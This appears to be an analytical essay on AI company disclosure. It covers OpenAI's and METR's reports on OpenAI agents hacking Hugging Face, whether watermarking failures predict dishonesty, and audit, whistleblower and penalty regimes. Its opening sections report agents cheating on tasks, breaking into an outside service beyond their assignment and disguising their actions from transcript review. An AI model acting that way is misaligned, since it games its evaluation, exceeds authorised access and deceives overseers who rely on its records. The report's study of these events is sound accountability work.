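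OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet the staff who handled the June alert had identified it. The date when the company knew therefore depends on whether you count what its staff knew or only what its leaders knew. OpenAI may well be right about its leaders, but a reader who saw only its statement would think the company had been less well informed than it was.

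The report's introduction has a similar gap. It says that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but the alerts in June and early July appear only in a later section. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on those alerts. Readers can compare a report's summary with its details without inside access.

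OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public notice, on 21 July, that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately described the alert two days before, but the notice didn't mention the earlier alerts. The omission is easier to excuse in a notice that OpenAI labelled preliminary than in a final report, and OpenAI published the missing facts five weeks later.

The notice described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI added a dated update explaining that it had never meant to do so. It left the original wording below the update, so readers can see what changed.

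OpenAI's openness about the July break-in is weak evidence that it would report an incident nobody else knew about. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the connection would probably have come out anyway. The May cases are better evidence, because no outsider had reported them and OpenAI published them even though they made its failure to act in June look worse. But it did so only after the July break-in had led it to investigate.

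On 6 July, the day after OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service, it told the software's outside developer about the security flaw they had used.

### METR's account of the same events

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour independently. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the researchers published a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

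METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' access in detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and whether the data was complete. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

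The two reports agree on the main events: agents set up a message board on 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and agents running on both models took part. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI used METR's findings in its own report. Hugging Face's evidence is more independent, because before the two companies compared findings, it had traced the attack to the same storage account that OpenAI found.

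METR's largest addition was an account of how the agents worked together and why. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to cheat. METR also describes agents that joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

The reports also differ about the motive. In July OpenAI said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

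The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If agents want the answers, a company can protect itself by hiding them better. Agents that are trying to fool the scorer may also interfere with the records that investigators rely on. METR found such interference in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents had made some of their actions look like different ones. METR saw only small-scale cases, but they are a reason to be careful with any account of the incident based on transcripts, including METR's own.

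METR acknowledges other weaknesses in its work. The data didn't capture all the relevant activity, and there was so much data that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The terms of access also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while METR's private report to the company had over a hundred. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text says so. This statement is useful because it tells readers whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered.

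OpenAI also suggested changes to the draft, and METR altered some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledges that in some of these decisions it considered its relationships with AI companies and the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that US plane crash investigators have.

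That criticism seems too harsh when applied to the agents' behaviour, because METR saw a great deal of raw evidence and reached a different view from OpenAI's first one. It is much stronger when applied to the company's behaviour. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were all out of scope. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

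OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, so that check wasn't independent. METR's report therefore can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or what its leaders knew when the tests resumed on 7 July. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. To establish why the test continued and what leaders knew, investigators would also need OpenAI's internal messages and interviews with the staff who handled the alerts.

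## What a marking failure says about a company's other reports

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's internal messages about its security tests, but they can check within minutes whether a ChatGPT picture has a watermark. If the watermark is missing, they may take that as evidence about the company's honesty in general and doubt its account of the tests.

### The argument and its weak points

A company knows that anyone can check its marks, so it has more reason to keep its word on marking than on, say, the security of its model weights, where outsiders would rarely catch a broken promise. If it breaks its word on marking anyway, it either doesn't mind getting caught or is too disorganised to do what it promised. Both faults would do more harm where nobody is checking, so readers should arguably expect its other reports to be worse.

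The first weakness is that an easy check motivates a company to comply only if failing it has consequences. Until August 2026, neither California nor the EU penalised missing marks, so a company risked little by neglecting them. It might still have taken great care over its tests for biological weapons, where a false report could do far more damage.

The argument also assumes that the two failures would have the same cause. The engineers who build an image tool may never meet the staff who test models for dangerous capabilities. Marking also depends on partners, such as the platforms that strip metadata and the apps that build on another company's model. Marking may drive users away, as OpenAI's survey suggested, and a company that avoids it for that reason may still report its test results truthfully.

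A company that fails to mark its output often hasn't said anything false. When OpenAI held back its text watermark, it had never promised to mark text. If a company breaks a promise to mark pictures, readers have a reason to discount its other promises, but breaking a promise is different from misreporting what it has already done.

The companies' records don't fit the argument neatly, because a company can do well on marking and badly elsewhere. Researchers found AI metadata on xAI's pictures in 2025, the year xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework and released a model that broke the framework's rule on lying. Google was watermarking images well before any law required it, but it gave British lawmakers an incomplete answer about the outside testing of Gemini 2.5. Two cases can't settle whether marking is a good guide to a company's other reports.

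### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change a reader's mind. The percentages in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a reader starts out 70 percent confident that a company's safety reports are accurate. Suppose also that testers would find missing marks at 50 percent of companies with accurate reports and at 80 percent of companies with inaccurate ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, 700 would have accurate reports, and 350 of those would have missing marks. Of the 300 with inaccurate reports, 240 would have missing marks. So if testers find missing marks at a company, the chance that its reports are accurate is 350 out of 590, or about 59 percent.

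Suppose the testers find that the company made a false statement about its marking. This happens at 5 percent of the companies with accurate safety reports, or 35 companies, and at 40 percent of the others, or 120 companies. The reader's confidence that the company's safety reports are accurate should then fall to 35 out of 155, or about 23 percent.

How far a failure lowers confidence in a company's other reports depends on how much more common it is among inaccurate reporters than accurate ones. Missing marks are 1.6 times as common among inaccurate reporters, while false statements are eight times as common. If 80 percent of inaccurate reporters but only 10 percent of accurate ones had missing marks, a missing mark would lower confidence as much as a false statement does.

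A marking failure therefore counts most against a company's other reports if careful companies rarely fail to mark their output. That seems unlikely, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable mark on 31 of the 50 image systems they tested in 2025. Many of those systems came from small firms that had promised nothing, so that share can't directly replace the 50 percent in the example. But a failure this common can't be strong evidence of unusual dishonesty.

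Finding that a company's marks work should raise the reader's confidence in its other reports. In the example, 350 accurate and 60 inaccurate reporters would pass the test, which would raise that confidence to about 85 percent. If a law made nearly every company mark its content, and 95 percent of both groups passed, a pass would leave confidence unchanged at 70 percent.

Repeated failures are easy to overcount. A tester who finds marks missing in five of a company's products can apply the ratio of 1.6 five times only if the products fail independently, which would bring the figure to 18 percent. If all five use the same faulty software to save files, the tester has found one fault and should apply the ratio once, which leaves the figure near 59 percent.

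### Comparing marking with overall grades

Companies credited with marking their text did not get better safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, as they should have if marking were a good sign of how a company behaves in general. The four companies with text marks (Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) averaged about 1.06 overall, on a scale where a C is worth 2. The other five averaged about 1.45. Anthropic ranked first, although the index's staff had found no text mark.

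With only nine companies, chance can easily produce a gap of this size, so the gap does not show that marking is a bad sign. In 65 of the 126 ways to split nine companies into groups of four and five, the groups' averages differ by at least as much as they do here.

The result also depends on which companies count as marking their content:

| Companies counted as marking | Their average grade | Average of the others |
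|---|---|---|
| The four credited with text marks | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| The six credited with image marks or metadata (the same four, plus Meta and OpenAI) | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| The four credited with text marks, plus Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.53 | 0.77 |

The last row adds Anthropic and OpenAI to the marking group. Both adopted text watermarks because of EU law, after the index stopped collecting evidence in June. Adding them reverses the result, although their grades stay the same. Adopting watermarks to meet an EU deadline is poor evidence of whether a company's earlier safety reports were honest.

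Three of the four companies in the marking group got their credit because Chinese rules require marking. FLI says these companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. Without them, the group contains only Google DeepMind, whose score of 2.01 is better than the other group's average.

The main problem is that the grades measure safety practice rather than honesty, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A company that truthfully reported having no plan for a dangerous model would deserve a low grade, while one that invented a good plan might get a high grade, since FLI has to take official reports as truthful.

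The index contains some evidence on whether companies do what they say. FLI's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba on whistleblowing didn't match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. FLI had credited two of these four companies with marking text, but not the other two, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that marking predicts good conduct. The comparison is also incomplete, because reviewers had little evidence about whistleblowing at several of the other companies.

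### Whether marking goes with keeping other promises

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on marking and seven other White House commitments. Fourteen companies got full scores on marking, but their average scores on the other seven commitments ranged from 22 percent at Palantir and 23 percent at Scale AI to 83 percent at OpenAI. A full score on marking therefore gives almost no indication of how a company did on the rest.

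That is partly because half of the sixteen got their marking points by default. The eight companies that make pictures or sound give a fairer comparison:

| Company | Marking | Average of the other seven commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 83% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 70% |
| Google | 100% | 68% |
| Meta | 100% | 58% |
| Amazon | 100% | 55% |
| Adobe | 100% | 25% |
| Stability AI | 75% | 24% |
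| Apple | 0% | 13% |

The argument has some support here, because the two companies that lost points on marking also had the lowest averages elsewhere. But Adobe, which had a full score on marking, did barely better elsewhere than Stability AI, and Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, which would have lowered all its scores.

The method could also produce this pattern by itself, because a company that publishes little will tend to score badly on every commitment. The table may show only that companies that write a lot about marking also write a lot about other things. It can't show whether companies that fail at marking are also more likely to publish false reports.

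Wang and colleagues also doubt that large companies behave consistently, because they found that a company may improve in one part of its business while getting worse in another. If that's right, an outsider judging a company's security should look for evidence about security, even if evidence about marking is much easier to get.

### A study that would answer the question

A decisive study would need to measure how well each company marks its content and how often its other statements turn out to be true. To check the other statements, researchers could collect many dated claims from each company and have independent checkers test every one later.

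Anyone checking a company's other reports should save a copy of each claim on the day the company publishes it, so that they can tell if it is later reworded. They should pick claims at random from system cards, policies and incident notices, because picking the ones that look suspicious would make every company seem less honest than it is.

Each entry has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. For instance, the Indian Express article *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reported in August 2026 that text from existing Claude models would also carry watermarks "in the coming months". The researchers would record this as a promise and return to it after the EU's December deadline. Given Desyatirikov's test results, they could then record it as probably kept for Claude Sonnet 5 and unresolved for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's later statement that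 both models were marked would be a separate entry, because it is a claim of fact rather than a promise.

The checkers shouldn't know how the company did on marking, since a bad result could make them judge its other reports more harshly. They would use direct tests where possible, and otherwise auditors' findings, court documents or the records of other organisations involved in an incident. They would then use rules they had written beforehand to classify each factual claim as true, false, misleading because of an omission, or unresolved.

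Unresolved claims could make the study's results unreliable. Suppose the checkers settled 95 percent of the claims about marking but only 20 percent of those about security. The settled security claims would probably include unusually many that came to light through leaks or break-ins, so they wouldn't be representative of the rest. To avoid this, companies would have to let auditors examine a random selection of the claims that outsiders can't check. Few companies would volunteer, and those that did might be the most honest.

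The study would also need enough companies, because even thousands of claims from nine companies would provide only nine comparisons between marking and accuracy. With nine, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 30 companies, the study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. If each of the 30 had 40 settled claims, or 1,200 in total, the measured rate for a company whose true accuracy is 80 percent would typically be off by about six percentage points, which is tolerable. The 103 signatories to the provider section of the EU code include enough companies, although many are small firms that may publish few safety reports.

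The researchers should compare companies that faced the same legal duties when they were tested, and check whether a company's marking record in one year predicts the accuracy of its other claims in the next. The measured percentages would replace the invented ones in the worked example.

An easier start would be to go through the sources that Wang and colleagues published with their 480 scores and check the claims that outsiders can still test.

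### How far to revise one's trust

Until someone does this work, readers have to rely on judgement. A reasonable starting point, as in the table, is to treat a broken promise mainly as a reason to doubt a company's other promises, and a false statement mainly as a reason to doubt its other statements of fact.

| Finding about marking | Trust in the company's other promises | Trust in its other factual reports |
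|---|---|---|
| No promise or law covered the content | No change | No change |
| A platform or user removed the mark | No change for the toolmaker | No change, unless the toolmaker had said the mark would survive |
| The tool never added a promised mark | Clearly lower, especially for promises that are expensive to keep | Slightly lower |
| The company left an outdated claim on its website | Slightly lower | Slightly lower, and clearly lower if it ignored a warning |
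| The company knew about a gap and hid it | Lower | Much lower for completeness, somewhat lower for accuracy |
| The company knowingly made a false statement | Much lower | Much lower |
| The marks work as promised | Somewhat higher if no law required them | Slightly higher at most |

The European Commission says content generated before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a mark under the new rules, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. An unmarked essay that Claude wrote in July 2026 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke the law.

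A false statement made by mistake should count against a company less than a lie, particularly if the company corrects it promptly and explains how it happened. If the company repeats the claim after seeing evidence against it, readers should assume it might do the same with claims about a safety test. They should lose the most trust in reports by the same people, or on subjects where the truth would be similarly damaging to the company.

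Lower trust in a company is a reason to ask for more outside evidence, but it shouldn't count against evidence that outsiders have already gathered. METR's researchers read many transcripts before describing how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a missing watermark on a ChatGPT picture is no reason to doubt their findings.

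## Making company disclosure reliable

METR's researchers could read the agents' transcripts but couldn't check what OpenAI's leaders had known, because OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine. Several measures would give companies less control over what outsiders can examine. These measures are best built in order, because each depends on the ones before. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and nobody can fine a company for a false statement without evidence that it was false.

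### Dated claims and standard reports

The easiest measure is to get companies to name a product, a date and a number in each claim, as in the rewritten promise for Amazon's Nova. A company then can't use vague wording as a defense. But it may respond by promising less, and it can still change the claim later, as four companies did with their pledges to pause.

California's SB 53 makes quiet changes harder. Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, along with its reasons. The law also requires a report on each new frontier model no later than the day of release. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. (A large developer is one with over $500 million in annual revenue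 and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.)

If this law had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google's 22-day delay would probably have broken it. Google might have replied that an "experimental" release didn't count, since the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would be hard to argue about a free product open to everyone. The dispute over Deep Think could easily happen again, because the law covers "substantially modified" models but each company's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

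The duty to report incidents is narrow. A company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, but losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's agents hurt no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not have counted on that basis. It might have counted under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, because METR found agents disguising their actions. But that clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so it is debatable whether the break-in had to be reported.

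Companies also often leave out what readers need to interpret a test, and a standard reporting format helps with this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes one for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. The criteria include how human experts did on the same test and how the company reached its conclusion from the results. OpenAI's report on o3 gave the experts' results but didn't explain its conclusion, and a checklist would have made that gap obvious.

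Reviewers can also apply the checklist to existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out. Any gaps in those reports show what information readers lacked, but not that a company ignored the standard.

STREAM has the same weakness as the transparency index, because a company could meet all 28 criteria with wrong figures. But a wrong figure is easier to catch in a detailed report. Anthropic and METR got very different scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same test. If both had published which tools and how many attempts they gave the model, readers could have judged why the scores differed.

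### Access to the evidence

A public detector lets anyone test a company's claims about marking AI-generated content without the company's permission, which is why California now requires one. The detector can fail if the company runs it badly, and it also helps people who want to remove the marks. Outsiders have no such tool for testing claims about unreleased models or a company's security, so they have to inspect these inside the company.

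In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Their job would include checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

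Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

In November, the arrangement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

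METR was allowed to reveal that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The public has to trust METR's interpretation, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

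OpenAI has not gone as far as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may yet keep that promise. Until it does, it makes sense to count Altman's promise separately from the White House commitments.

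It also matters who gets access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

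Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and their ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint. The rest still applies because Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. METR's close ties to AI companies haven't kept it from publishing criticism or from disagreeing with OpenAI about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the ties are a good reason to want a second evaluator that doesn't have them.

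### When companies choose their auditors

An audit goes further than access because the auditor judges the evidence against stated criteria. It can fail if the auditor wants to please the company that pays for it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the extent of this problem.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

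Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

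The result is strong evidence that payment and selection matter, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence about which part of the system caused the effect, since the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Copying only one of them might not produce the same result.

AI companies choose their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. But engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney, measure again and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI model may change between two tests, and there is no agreed measure of whether it is safe enough to release. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, which may be harder in AI, where METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

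Some of the design could still work. A group of AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign each of them an evaluator from an approved list. A second evaluator could then repeat a random tenth of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. With few evaluators on the list, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but companies would no longer choose or pay their own evaluators. The repeated tests would be useful even if companies could still choose their evaluators.

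### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 leaves that right with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The signatories promised four layers of checks. A company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. The company then brings in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that staff fix the problems. None of these layers requires the company to publish anything.

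The accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also doesn't define independence. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes how this could go wrong without anyone lying. A company hires a firm that helped design its controls, agrees on a narrow scope and gets a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but her example is still convincing.

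She recommends that auditors disclose their business ties before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept review by others. California legislators had already proposed rules of this kind in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI companies, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. Enrolment makes a bad auditor easier to identify but doesn't change who pays the auditor. SB 813 also offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

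In early December the accord's signatories met officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. So the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. The gap may not matter much if the auditors spend January learning how the company works, but it gives the company time to write standards it already meets.

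### Staff who know what happened

Even a good auditor can miss a gap that a company decides to hide. Staff may know about the gap, and protecting those who report it is the most direct way to uncover it.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also bars contracts that forbid such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

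SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that an image tool has stopped adding watermarks probably isn't one of them. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, might protect an employee who reports a breach of the marking law to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't protect staff who go to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's unreleased text watermark.

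The public may also see little of what staff report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. This secrecy makes it safer for staff to come forward, but an outsider comparing two companies won't be able to tell which one the reports were about.

### The chemical industry without penalties

Companies sometimes argue that they can police each other without penalties, because a scandal at one harms them all. The American chemical industry tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. In 1989 its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

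Responsible Care had six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required members to work on reducing waste, for instance, but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. No outsider had to verify the results, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

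King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether joining the chemical industry's Responsible Care program led companies to pollute less. They used emissions figures for 1987 to 1996, which US law required factories to report, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type.

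Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They also considered that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safest reading is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster.

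The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so any member could have pointed to real progress and credited the programme. Only the comparison with non-members showed that this credit was misplaced.

King and Lenox contrasted this with the nuclear industry's programme, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. Fewer companies took part in that programme, and a government regulator backed it. The industry body twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", though they warned against building a general theory on one programme.

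By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King looks back on the study and cites a federal report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He concludes that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat that disciplines members, an impartial check on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

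The White House accord looks a lot like early Responsible Care, in that its members write their own standards and face no penalty for ignoring them. Unlike the chemical programme, it calls for outside auditors from the start. But King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law made every large factory report the same figures in the same format. Nobody could yet do a similar study of AI companies' safety work, which is another argument for standard reports.

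### How large a fine has to be

A company that overstates its safety gains something, such as a contract or an earlier release. If it thinks only about money, overstating doesn't pay when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that it gets caught and fined, F is the fine and G is the gain.

Suppose a company gains $10 million from a false statement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework, but it caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay the full fine for one violation, it would come out $9 million ahead. The attorney general would have to win the maximum fine for more than ten separate violations before the company lost money.

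An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That would have offset the gain only if the company was certain to be caught. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so its penalties would also be too small to offset the gain.

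The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose AI models. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million. The maximum fine would deter the company from pursuing a $10 million gain if its chance of paying the fine were above about 1.7 percent ($10 million divided by $600 million).

A false statement is less likely to lead to a fine than to be discovered, because the authorities also have to prove their case. SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If outsiders discover one false statement in five and the authorities win a quarter of those cases, the chance of a fine is 5 percent. The expected fine would then be $50,000 at California's maximum and $30 million at the EU's.

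A company caught lying can lose customers as well as pay a fine. If it stood to lose $60 million of business and pay a $1 million fine, it would risk $61 million in total, and a chance of exposure above about 16 percent would be enough to deter it. Nearly all of that deterrence would come from the lost business. A small fine may therefore still be useful if the investigation behind it produces a public finding that customers believe.

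The calculation treats a company as one person who weighs the odds, but a manager may overstate a result to meet a deadline and never think about the fine. The fines also cover only some statements. California's ban deals with catastrophic risk, so a false claim about watermarks falls outside it. In the EU, a company can be fined for answering a Commission request with misleading information, but that rule doesn't cover a misleading blog post.

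Heavier fines could also make companies say less. A lawyer worried about a $600 million penalty will cut every sentence that might turn out to be wrong. SB 53 limits this by making some reports compulsory, so a company can also break the law by failing to report. Its good-faith exemption also makes it safer to publish an honest estimate.

### The arrangements compared

Of the arrangements in the table, the EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, which is separate from its code on marking, comes closest to a standing duty to use outside testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

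| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Who picks the outside checker? | What must the company publish? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No outside check required | Its framework, changes to it, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | The company, which also pays | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk (fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office) | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
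| White House accord | No | The company, which also pays | Nothing under the four layers | Deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Anthropic | No legal duty, but METR publishes its findings with redactions | METR has published one assessment under the new access |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | No | OpenAI | No legal duty | Agreements signed with four assessors |

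The binding arrangements mostly concern documents, and companies grant the deepest outside access voluntarily. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties, so a company that barely uses them could comply by saying so.

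### What the measures cost

Companies most often object that disclosure would reveal confidential information. Some disclosures could also harm the public, since a full account of a biology test could help someone make a weapon. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Investigators could later compare the original with the redacted version. The trade secret exemption needs the most scrutiny, because commercially valuable information can also be what readers most need, as METR found at Anthropic.

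Audits would burden small companies more. A $500,000 audit takes 5 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.0025 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Desai warns that if only large firms can afford audits, much of the market will go unaudited, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

SB 53 varies its disclosure requirements mainly by company size. A frontier model developer with revenue of $500 million or less publishes a shorter report and doesn't need a framework. It still can't make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies might one day pose serious risks too. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger better, but a company would have to test the model before it knew which rules applied.

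Audits can also turn into box-ticking, in which people check that a document exists but not whether it helps. The accord makes this more likely because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would pass if it stopped half. SB 53 has a similar weakness, as Anthropic's thin legal framework showed.

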